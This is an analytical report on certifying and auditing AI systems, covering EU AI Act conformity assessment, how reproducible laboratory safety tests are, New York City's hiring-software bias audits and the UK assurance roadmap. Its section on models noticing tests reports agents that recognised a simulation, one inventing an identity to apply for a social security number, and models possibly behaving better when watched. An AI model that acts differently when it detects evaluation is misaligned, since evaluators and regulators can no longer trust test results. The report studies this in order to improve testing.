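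The museum company would need a new assessment if it began selling its software to estimate visitors' ages, because that would change the software's purpose. It may not need one if it retrains the software every month on new images. For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in the technical documentation and they were part of the first assessment.

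This is more practical than the Common Criteria rule that ties a certificate to one version, because planned updates no longer make the certificate obsolete. But it gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as possible, and the assessor has to judge a plan for updates that nobody has made yet. A useful plan would state which parts may change, which tests must follow each update, and which results would stop a release.

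The provider also has a financial reason to call a change minor. A provider with a notified body's certificate must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance, but one that assesses itself decides alone whether a change is minor. Market surveillance authorities may then learn of a mistake only after something goes wrong.

If the museum software runs on another company's model, an update to that model could also change the software's answers overnight. The Omnibus requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. The agreement could include notice of every update, though a small provider may lack the bargaining power to get it.

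### Standards, authorities and bodies in 2026

The Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards, and their joint committee JTC 21 is doing the work. Autischer and colleagues report that the Commission revised the original deadline and that the work would continue into 2026. In July 2026, the Omnibus still gave delayed standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Besides the draft on quality management, the German engineering association VDE points to prEN 18285, a draft on the work of notified bodies.

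The duties for Annex III systems, due to start in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Companies had complained about cost, paperwork, overlapping product laws and unfinished standards, according to Wery (2026) in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*. The delay does not cover the rules on notifying authorities and notified bodies, so member states can already designate bodies.

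The postponement could last much longer for some products. If a provider has put at least one unit of a system on the market before the new rules start, it can keep selling the same type and model without certification until it significantly changes the design. The museum company could release its system in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. AI products usually change quickly, which limits the benefit, but the exemption gives companies a reason to keep old designs. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

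Many member states were also late in setting up their authorities. On 17 June 2026, artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the Act, listed the status of national authorities as clear in nine countries, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria, for example, had not appointed its market surveillance or notifying authorities. By contrast, all 27 countries had named the authorities that protect fundamental rights under the Act.

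Germany decided to make its accreditation body, DAkkS, the notifying authority and its Federal Network Agency the market surveillance authority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*. Having DAkkS handle both accreditation and designation would avoid a second assessment by officials with less experience of certifiers, but an error in accreditation could easily carry over into designation. The Bundesrat, the upper chamber, has since cleared the way for Germany's implementing law. In *KI-MIG*, TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV certification companies, welcomes the Federal Network Agency's central role in market surveillance and asks for capacity to be built up quickly.

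The AIQI Consortium said in an FAQ that was online in January 2026 that it knew of no notified bodies under the Act, because most member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would designate them. The June figures suggest that many countries still could not designate one by the summer. A provider can look for newer designations in NANDO, the Commission's public register, and should check that the body's codes cover its kind of system.

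Existing notified bodies can fill part of the gap. A body that already assesses medical devices, for example, may also assess the AI in them if its earlier designation process checked certain AI Act requirements on independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The duties for AI in products begin six months after that deadline. Read literally, the preamble to the Omnibus limits the interim power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire before manufacturers must have their AI assessed. But the article itself sets only a deadline for applying, so a body with a pending application may be able to continue. The Commission should settle this well before 2028, since manufacturers need to book assessments in advance.

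### Should providers assess themselves?

The first argument for widespread self-assessment is that notified bodies have limited capacity. If every recruitment and credit system needed a notified body in December 2027, providers would probably face long waits, as medical device makers did under their new rules. Large companies could withstand the delay more easily than small ones. New assessors working in a hurry might also assess a system less well than a conscientious provider, who knows it far better.

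Self-assessment can also improve products. Autischer and colleagues used their findings to get better data, raise accuracy and make the results fairer across demographic groups. A company that treats an assessment as part of development may learn more from it than one that prepares a file for an outsider. EU law also lets many makers of ordinary products, including kettles, declare their own compliance.

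But a kettle maker can follow agreed tests with numerical limits, while an AI provider often has to decide for itself what counts as fair or accurate enough. The emotion recognition study also shows how much freedom self-assessors have. The researchers concluded that the improved system they had built met the criteria, but they examined only two of the catalogue's six dimensions. For lack of time, they left out others that carried a similar level of risk. They were open about this, but a company with a launch date has less reason to disclose such gaps.

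The provider also has discretion earlier, when it classifies its system. It may conclude that a system in one of the Annex III areas poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must document this conclusion and register the system, but the Omnibus reduced the information it has to register.

The Act also lets authorities check systems after sale. Market surveillance authorities can investigate and impose fines, and the authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain a provider's documentation through them. These powers are a serious deterrent if someone notices a problem. A person whose kettle catches fire will complain, but a job applicant whom software ranks too low usually receives an ordinary rejection and may not know that software was involved.

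Outside assessment is therefore most justified for systems whose victims are unlikely to detect the harm. By that measure, it is hard to see why an emotion-sensing art installation should need a notified body when recruitment and credit software never does. The Commission can change this without a new law by extending the third-party procedure to any of the other seven areas. It must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could gather evidence on the first point by having notified bodies reassess a random sample of systems that providers had approved themselves.

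### Assessors outside the EU

A notified body must normally be a legal entity in a member state. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, a foreign body may also do the work if the EU has concluded an agreement with its country and the body either meets the requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. Even then, the Act provides only that the body "may be authorised".

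A British or American certifier could therefore hold accreditation from a Global ACI signatory and employ excellent AI assessors, but its approval would not satisfy the Act without an agreement between its country and the EU. The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39 Conformity Assessment Bodies of Third Countries*, supports mutual recognition in line with the EU's World Trade Organization commitments. The EU has recognition agreements with countries including Switzerland, Japan and the United States, but these cover specific sectors, and none appears to cover assessments under the AI Act yet.

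Negotiating such a chapter will be difficult while the EU lacks a settled practice that a partner could match. The two sides would have to compare how their assessors test for bias or robustness, and Europe's own notified bodies have barely begun such testing. A foreign certifier that wants to enter the market sooner can set up a company in a member state and apply for designation there. That company would need its own qualified staff, because the Act does not let a notified body rely on a foreign parent for all its expertise.

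## Testing AI systems so that laboratories agree

If a notified body is not satisfied with a provider's tests, it must test the AI system itself. Others can rely on its result only if another competent laboratory would have got much the same one. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, gives good reason to expect this agreement when the product is a kettle. Laboratories that test AI systems could already follow most of the standard's general rules, but they have no agreed quantity to measure for many of the properties people care about.

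### What an accredited AI laboratory would need

A laboratory that wants accreditation to test how often chatbots give harmful answers first needs a measurand, the precisely defined quantity that the test measures. "Harmfulness" is too vague, but the measurand might be the share of answers that give practical help with a crime. The definition would also specify the test conditions, such as one version of the chatbot, default settings, and a defined set of prompts given once each in English, because changing any of these could change the result.

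The laboratory also needs a validated method, meaning one it has shown to work. If another AI model grades the answers, the laboratory should know how often that grader misses a harmful answer or flags a harmless one. The laboratory also needs to state an uncertainty for each result that covers at least chance variation in the choice of prompts and likely grading errors.

Reference data let a laboratory check its own accuracy. An AI laboratory could grade stored answers that experts have already graded, then compare its grades with theirs. It should also take part in proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure the same item and an organiser compares their results. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) includes organisers of proficiency tests and producers of reference materials among the bodies that can obtain accreditation, but somebody still has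 to run the tests and produce the materials for AI.

A laboratory's accreditation, like a certifier's, would cover only the work in its scope. A laboratory accredited to count harmful answers in English might not be accredited to measure bias in recruitment software.

### Procedures without measurands

Kuch and Kirmes argue that the procedures for certifying AI mostly exist. They match each part of an AI system to kinds of assessment that the ISO/IEC 17000 series already covers. The table lists their matches, with example questions about the car repair software described earlier.

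| Part | Kinds of assessment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Audit | Does the company act on complaints about bad estimates? |
| Dataset | Inspection, testing | Do the photographs include enough older cars? |
| AI model | Inspection, validation, testing | How far are the estimates from the real costs? |
| Software for users | Inspection, testing | Does the program reject a blurred photograph? |
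| Hardware | Inspection, testing | Does the camera work in poor light? |
| Whole system | Product certification with surveillance | Does the product meet the scheme's requirements, and does it continue to? |

Certifiers already combine such assessments under ISO/IEC 17065 for medical products that mix hardware and software, so Kuch and Kirmes see no need for another general standard at this level. In their view, AI still lacks certification schemes, objective measurands for properties such as bias and robustness, reproducible test methods, and perhaps synthetic reference datasets for laboratories.

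Developers already have many tests for bias and robustness, but a developer can pick a test that suits its own model and use it only to compare successive versions. A conformity test has to work on competing products, and its results have to mean the same thing for each. Kuch and Kirmes want recognised standards bodies to agree on these test methods internationally, because mutual recognition between countries depends on it.

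People who test AI for governments are less confident that lack of agreement is the main problem. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by nine members of an international network of AI safety institutes. Because testing AI agents is so new, the paper concentrates on problems with the methods and treats the scores as secondary. CEN-CENELEC describes a related difficulty with medical software. Nobody can test software exhaustively, so notified bodies used to expect manufacturers to have their whole quality system assessed.

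Kuch and Kirmes partly concede the point. They think assessors can examine rule-based systems with some certainty, but lack a scientific basis for deciding whether a complex neural network conforms. For such networks, the procedures exist but are of little use yet. A laboratory can have excellent rules for training staff and storing samples before anyone has invented the instrument it needs. Even if a committee agreed on a measure of robustness next month, that measure might be as misleading as the kettle test that stopped after one boil.

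### Two laboratories and a 3% limit

Even with a good measurand, laboratories need a way to decide how close two results should be. Suppose two laboratories each put 500 prompts to the same chatbot. Laboratory A finds 10 harmful answers (2%) and laboratory B finds 20 (4%). Proficiency tests often use a score called E to compare such results:

E = difference / √(U₁² + U₂²)

U is the uncertainty of each result, taken here as twice its standard error. For a share p of n prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives a U of about 1.25 percentage points for A and 1.75 for B, so E is 2 / √(1.25² + 1.75²), or about 0.93. By convention, two results agree if E is at most 1, so these laboratories agree.

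Suppose a certification scheme sets a limit of 3%. The chatbot passes at A and fails at B, even though the laboratories agree. A company that failed at one laboratory would have reason to try another. The scheme could prevent this by passing a product only if its result plus the uncertainty is below the limit. A's result would then count as 3.25%, and the chatbot would fail at both. This rule protects users, but it fails some good products whose makers did not pay for enough prompts.

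If each laboratory used 2,000 prompts and got the same percentages as before, both uncertainties would halve and E would rise to about 1.86, so the laboratories would disagree. A's result would be clearly below 3% and B's clearly above it, and the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

The calculation assumes that:

- each laboratory drew its prompts at random, and separately from the other, from the same large pool;
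- the prompts are unrelated to one another;
- both laboratories tested the same version with the same settings;
- the graders made no mistakes.

It also uses an approximation that works less well when harmful answers are very rare.

These assumptions matter a lot. If both laboratories had used the same 500 prompts, the choice of prompts could not explain the difference. If all ten prompts that produced harmful answers at A also did so at B, E would be about 1.6 and the laboratories would disagree. But if the 500 prompts were 50 questions in ten wordings each, and the wording did not affect the chatbot's answers, each uncertainty would be about three times as large.

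Grading errors could matter even more. If 2% of a system's answers are harmful, a grader that also wrongly flags one in 50 harmless answers would report a rate of nearly 4%, and adding more prompts would not reveal the mistake.

### Ten languages and two kinds of grader

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include government AI safety institutes, runs joint exercises that are the closest equivalent to proficiency tests for AI. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the network's multilingual exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

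*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. Singapore ran the models, and both an AI judge and people at the participating institutes graded the answers.

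People and the AI judge disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the judge accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

The choice of grader could decide whether a model passes. In Japan's results, the AI judge found 11 of one model's answers to 400 Japanese prompts unacceptable (2.75%), while people who graded the same answers found 30 unacceptable (7.5%). With a limit of 3%, the model would pass if the AI judge graded it and fail if people did.

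Human graders are also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers sometimes disagreed significantly, and reviewers occasionally changed their minds on a second reading. A French reviewer and an English one read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought they were detailed enough to act on. In Japan, the reviewers could see which model had written each answer and how the AI judge had graded it, which may have influenced them. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers.

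Some of the problems came from the prompts. Canadian reviewers pointed out that T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about copying it no longer tested what it was meant to there. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it. A measurand that looks the same in ten languages can therefore differ slightly in each.

Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This part of the exercise was the most like a proficiency test. But the headline results come from a single run per language, so they give little idea of how much results would usually differ between laboratories.

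### Agents with tools

The network's third exercise, in 2025, tested agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. These tests used simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, but the grading problems may well continue with newer models.

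An agent's behaviour gives graders more to disagree about than a single answer does. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask the user a question. Human graders failed them for starting, while some AI judges passed them because the harmful task was incomplete. It was also unclear whether an agent should send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. On some harmless tasks, an agent failed if it could not work the tools, and about 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. An agent could therefore raise its safety score by using tools better, without becoming more careful.

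The cybersecurity tests used two other models, which had ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the AI Office as one of the three members that ran them. The other two were Britain and Australia. All three started with the same basic set-up, then each varied different settings.

In the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 49% of the puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 57%. Two laboratories that tried each puzzle once could therefore easily report different lists of successes. Repeating the attempts helped, but Seah and colleagues found that ten attempts were not much better than five.

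When the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier puzzles fell by about 39%. The other model's score changed little, probably because separate settings limited how varied its output could be. A test report that gave only the temperature would omit settings that another laboratory would need to repeat the test.

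Faults in the tests lowered scores too. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A more capable model could probably have worked around many of these problems. But a laboratory that fixed the environment might report better scores for the same models, and the fixes could also change how the two models compared.

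### From joint exercise to proficiency test

The institutes ran these exercises to improve their methods, not to grade one another. They shared prompts, software and instructions, and mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. A proficiency test would need an independent organiser, the same test item for every laboratory, and a rule for deciding whose result was wrong.

An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, would make a good test item because every laboratory could have the same copy. The test could add one source of disagreement at a time:

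1. The laboratories grade the same 500 stored answers.
2. They put the same prompts to the model themselves and grade what comes back.
3. They write their own prompts from the definition of the measurand.

If the laboratories graded the stored answers differently, they would need clearer grading rules. If their results differed only when they wrote their own prompts, the definition would probably be too loose.

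The right result would be harder to establish in a test for harmful answers than in a chemical test, where the organiser can add a known amount of a substance to the sample. The organiser would have to rely on a panel of experts or on the average of all the laboratories' results, and that average could be wrong if most laboratories used the same faulty AI judge.

Some institutes are already examining grading more closely. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) ran a joint follow-up on agents that expose sensitive data during ordinary use, partly because people and automated graders may assess a task and its context differently.

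### Certificates for whole AI systems

Companies can already buy certificates for AI systems from TÜV Austria, which developed its TRUSTED AI scheme with a software research centre and the University of Linz. According to APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), a press release from the partners' joint venture, the scheme covers performance, robustness, secure software development and data protection, with each system assessed for a defined use. The venture's managing director, Michael Weberberger, claims that the necessary methods and tests are already available and that companies need not wait for the standards to be finished.

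This seems to contradict Kuch and Kirmes, but both could be right. A certifier can define its own measurand for one use, such as the share of cracked welds that a camera system misses, and test it competently, but another certifier might choose a different measurand, test data or limit. A buyer can therefore learn something from such a certificate but may struggle to compare it with one from another certifier.

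The press release does not mention accreditation, so a buyer should ask about it. The buyer should also ask who did each part of the work, since the partners offer everything from an initial gap analysis to technical inspections and the certificate.

The emotion recognition study by Autischer and colleagues shows how much discretion assessors have even when they follow a published catalogue. The improved system classified 68.2% of test images correctly, which met the 60% minimum but would have failed a 70% one. The largest gap in accuracy between racial groups was 7.9 percentage points, which the researchers considered acceptable. They also accepted an accuracy of only 45.6% for people aged 70 and over because older people were not the art installation's main audience, but they noted that for other uses the problem would have to be solved before certification.

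They also treated a rise in the system's confidence, from 27% to 78.7%, as an improvement in reliability. The old figure was barely above 25%, the confidence justified for a random guess among four emotions. But if the new figure is an average over all the test images, the system is about ten points more confident than its accuracy justifies. A laboratory that defined reliability as the match between confidence and accuracy would have criticised the system as overconfident. The fairness results are also uncertain, because software apparently estimated at least some of the ages and races in the data.

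### When the model changes or notices the test

Two laboratories may get different results if the developer updates the model between their tests. The AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully addresses whether a model's performance stays consistent after retraining. A test report should therefore give the exact model version, the test date, the settings, and any standing instructions or tools, much as a Common Criteria certificate names one version of a product. A laboratory that can reach the model only through the developer's online service has to trust the developer about which version it tested.

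Testing every update thoroughly would be expensive. If an update raised the true rate of harmful answers from 2% to 3%, a laboratory would need about 1,950 fresh prompts for each version before it could expect the difference to reach an E of 1. Even then, it would miss the change about half the time. Reusing the old prompts would make small changes easier to detect, but developers might train their models on prompts they had seen. A laboratory could keep its prompts secret and replace some of them each time.

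A model can answer the same prompt differently on another try, even if the model hasn't changed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related prompts.

Much of this drop could be simple arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each of four tries would get all four right only 88.5% of the time. The two scores are compatible because they measure different things. Someone with a single question will care about the success rate on one try, while a hospital that uses a model all day needs something closer to the rate of success on every try. Kelly and colleagues found that the gap between how often a model succeeded at least once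 in four tries and how often it succeeded every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across models.

The number of tries also affects the chance of getting a harmful answer. If each try had an independent 2% chance of producing one, somebody who tried 50 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one. A certificate that stated a rate of 2% would need to specify that the rate was for a single try.

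Repeating a test does not help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Seah and colleagues found a few agents that seemed to notice they were in a simulation. When asked, one invented an identity and applied for a social security number, while describing the task as an exercise with a fictional character. It might have refused if it had thought the task was real, in which case the test exaggerated the danger. A model could also behave better during a test, as PIP did during announced audits, and so look safer than it is.

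A proficiency test would probably miss this problem. If the model recognised the test in every laboratory, the laboratories could all get the same wrong result, with an E close to zero. To find the error, somebody would have to compare the test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, for example by grading a random sample of real conversations.

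## New York City's bias audits and the British roadmap

A New York City law requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software. The audits normally use records of how the software treated real applicants, so the software cannot behave better for a test than it does in use. The city tells auditors which ratio to calculate, but nobody accredits them. Britain has since published a plan to improve the quality of AI auditing and testing. It starts with the individuals who do the work and leaves accrediting their firms for later.

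### Who may audit

The New York City Council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants and candidates for promotion. It defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must test whether the software affects racial and sex groups differently.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) excludes any auditor who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. It also excludes anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor (the company that makes or sells the tool) or has a significant financial interest in either. An ordinary audit fee apparently doesn't count as such an interest. Someone who left the vendor just before the audit could qualify if they had never worked on the tool.

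The rule does not require auditors to have any training, experience or knowledge of statistics. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers, the department confirms that it keeps no list of approved auditors and that the law does not require approval.

### The impact ratio

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor first works out the share of each group that the tool selects. The groups are sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two. The auditor then compares each group with the most successful one:

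impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate

In the rule's own example, a tool that screens résumés selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%), the highest rate of any combined group, and 95 of 226 Black men (42.0%). The impact ratio for Black men is therefore about 0.81. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

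The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is 0.79, for Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selects 7 of the 17 women in this group, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Because ratios for such small groups are unreliable, an auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report the group's numbers.

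When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large difference in who gets interviewed. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups have equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of those are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

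The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and all the rates and ratios. It must also state when it began using the tool and how many people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The employer must give applicants at least ten business days' notice that it uses such a tool. The penalty for a violation is up to $1,500 a day.

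The law doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad result, although other laws still forbid discrimination. Illinois is more direct. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for them, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

### Few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for a job. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Including later checks, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time.

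These numbers don't establish how many employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such software, might have posted its audit where the students didn't find it, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply to its software. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Their sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent the whole city.

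The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

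Employers also have a reason to avoid finding out whether their software is biased. A published audit with a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the fines for having no audit.

### What the auditors did

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. The calculations were easy, but the data was hard to get. The law puts all its duties on employers, while the vendor often holds the records. Some vendors cited trade secrets or non-disclosure agreements, and one auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the data.

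Once auditors had the data, they had a lot of freedom in how they used it. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the American population is roughly half male and half female.

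The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor was. Some only calculated the ratios and wrote the report, while others prepared clients for the audit or advised them on reducing bias. A few thought an auditor should never give clients advice, a restriction American law largely imposes on financial auditors. Some employers had used their own staff because they considered another department independent. The city's rule excludes anyone who works for the employer, so these audits seem to have been invalid.

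Auditors had to decide how far to go beyond the required ratios. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), a proposal from practising auditors, adds checks of the company's governance and risk assessment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city does not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. Two auditors could therefore audit different things while both following the rules.

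The published audits had similar problems. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 reports by 11 auditors, covering 116 audits from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's impact ratio was below 0.8, so auditors did publish some unfavourable results. But 54% contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the most successful one. Most of these errors seem to have occurred because auditors interpreted the rules on which groups to compare differently.

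About 16% of the reports used test data. The city allows this when there is too little real data, but sets no other rules for test data. Some auditors generated random scores. Random scores come out about equal across groups however biased the tool is, so these audits provided no evidence about the software.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, which made many of the reassuring ratios much less certain than they looked. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The published ratio is 1. If those 50 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case for each group, 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants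 had the same mix of groups as the others.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the responsible department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

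The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, describes these potential violations as concerning the quality of the audits, the data and methods, the auditors' independence, and how employers had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, one of the most frequent auditors in the sample Gerchick and colleagues collected.

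The 17 were only potential violations, and the department declined to investigate all of them fully. It argued that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had the resources only to respond to complaints. But the hotline had lost most of the test complaints, so the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, agreeing among other things to consult the city's technology office, whose experts it had hardly used. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations itself.

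### What accreditation could have fixed

Groves and colleagues recommend common standards and oversight for auditors, possibly through a body like the PCAOB. The table shows which of New York's problems could have been reduced by accrediting the audit firms.

| Problem | Would accreditation have helped? |
|---|---|
| An employer decides that the law does not cover its tool | No, because no auditor ever sees the tool |
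| An audit finds a low ratio and the employer carries on | No, because the law requires no action |
| The median hides a difference among the top applicants | Hardly, because an accredited auditor would still have to report that ratio |
| A vendor withholds data | A little, if all accredited auditors refused to report on incomplete data |
| An auditor makes up scores or guesses applicants' race | Yes, because assessors could find this in the auditor's files |
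| An employer's own staff carry out the audit | Yes, because they would fail the test of independence |
| The city overlooks faults in published audits | Partly, because fewer faulty audits would reach the city |

The law's narrow scope was probably the larger failure. Accreditation would have improved some of the few dozen reports that researchers could find, but would have done nothing about the many employers that never hired an auditor. However, if the city widened the law without checking auditors' competence, many more applicants would have to rely on audits as poor as some that Gerchick and colleagues found.

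Accreditation would also leave the employer free to choose and pay its auditor. Gerchick and colleagues identify a separate problem that still needs a solution, "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will give it the answer it wants.

### Three routes in the British roadmap

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) aims to improve the market for AI assurance, its term for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. The roadmap does not make audits mandatory. The government counted more than 524 companies in this market, with about 12,500 employees, but independent firms made up a fairly small part of it. Customers had no clear way to judge the quality of the work.

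The roadmap compares three ways to help them:

- A professional body could certify or register individuals who have the necessary skills.
- A certifier could approve a particular assurance process, such as a firm's method for bias audits.
- UKAS could accredit the assurance firms themselves.

The government chose to start with individuals rather than firms. Assurance firms do such varied work that one set of requirements for all of them would be hard to write, and few technical standards yet exist to assess them against. Auditors also need many of the same skills whichever method becomes standard. Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre, found that auditors need to understand the law and a system's effects on society as well as the technology. Firms mostly trained their own auditors because useful courses were scarce or expensive.

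The government thought it was too early for a regulated profession with compulsory standards. It planned to form a consortium of professional bodies and organisations involved in standards and accreditation. In its first year, the consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different jobs require, and list the information that assurance firms need from their clients. A certification or registration scheme could follow, perhaps starting with auditors because auditing is more developed than most other kinds of AI assurance.

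A code of ethics is a sensible first step because it doesn't depend on agreement about how to measure bias. It could forbid auditors from making up data or auditing software they had helped to improve. But a voluntary code would probably have little effect on the auditors who most need it, since they could refuse to sign or withdraw when someone complained. Doctors and lawyers follow their professions' rules partly because they can lose the right to practise.

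The roadmap gives the AIQI Consortium, the international group on AI standards and assessment, only a supporting role. The new British consortium is to work closely with it and similar bodies. This could help keep British requirements close to those of other countries, which would matter to auditors with foreign clients.

The plans also included an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with a first round due in spring 2026. The roadmap is a policy paper and sets no date for certifying professionals, so ministers could drop or change the plans without a new law. When the roadmap appeared, UKAS was already piloting accreditation for bodies that certify AI management systems.

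### Certified people still need someone to check the certifier

The three routes overlap more than the roadmap suggests. A certificate for an AI auditor is worth little if the issuing body certifies anyone who pays. The UK government acknowledges that such certificates already exist, that their quality is hard to judge, and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them. UKAS could accredit the issuing bodies under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for certifying persons. The professional route may therefore need accreditation too, but for the issuing bodies rather than the audit firms.

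A personal certificate also leaves out much of what affects an audit, because the firm decides how many days its staff can spend on the work, whether it also sells advice to the client, and what happens if the client withholds data. In Gujarat, many qualified auditors still reported false figures. Accreditation would not guarantee honesty either, but it would give an outside body a reason to examine the firm's contracts, time records and finished audits.

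The roadmap suggests that, in the near term, assurance firms could have their own management systems certified by an accredited certifier. That certificate would provide much less evidence about a firm's bias audits than accreditation for bias auditing would.

### The case for accreditation first

Some people who do this work would change the order. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article based on interviews with AI evaluators, reports that Shea Brown would build accreditation first. Brown runs BABL AI, an assurance firm that produced 16% of the New York reports collected by Gerchick and colleagues. In Brown's experience, clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", because an impressive online profile does not show whether someone has ever done an audit.

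Brown's firm could gain if accreditation drove out less qualified competitors, but the evidence from New York supports the argument. An employer that received an audit based on random scores had a report that looked proper and contained all the required ratios. The employer would have needed some knowledge of statistics to see that the report was worthless, and a client with that knowledge has less need of accreditation.

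Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a cybersecurity and compliance firm, adds that a company paid by its clients cannot establish its own impartiality, so accreditors need to check that everyone follows the same rules. A code of ethics would state those rules, but someone would still have to review the audits.

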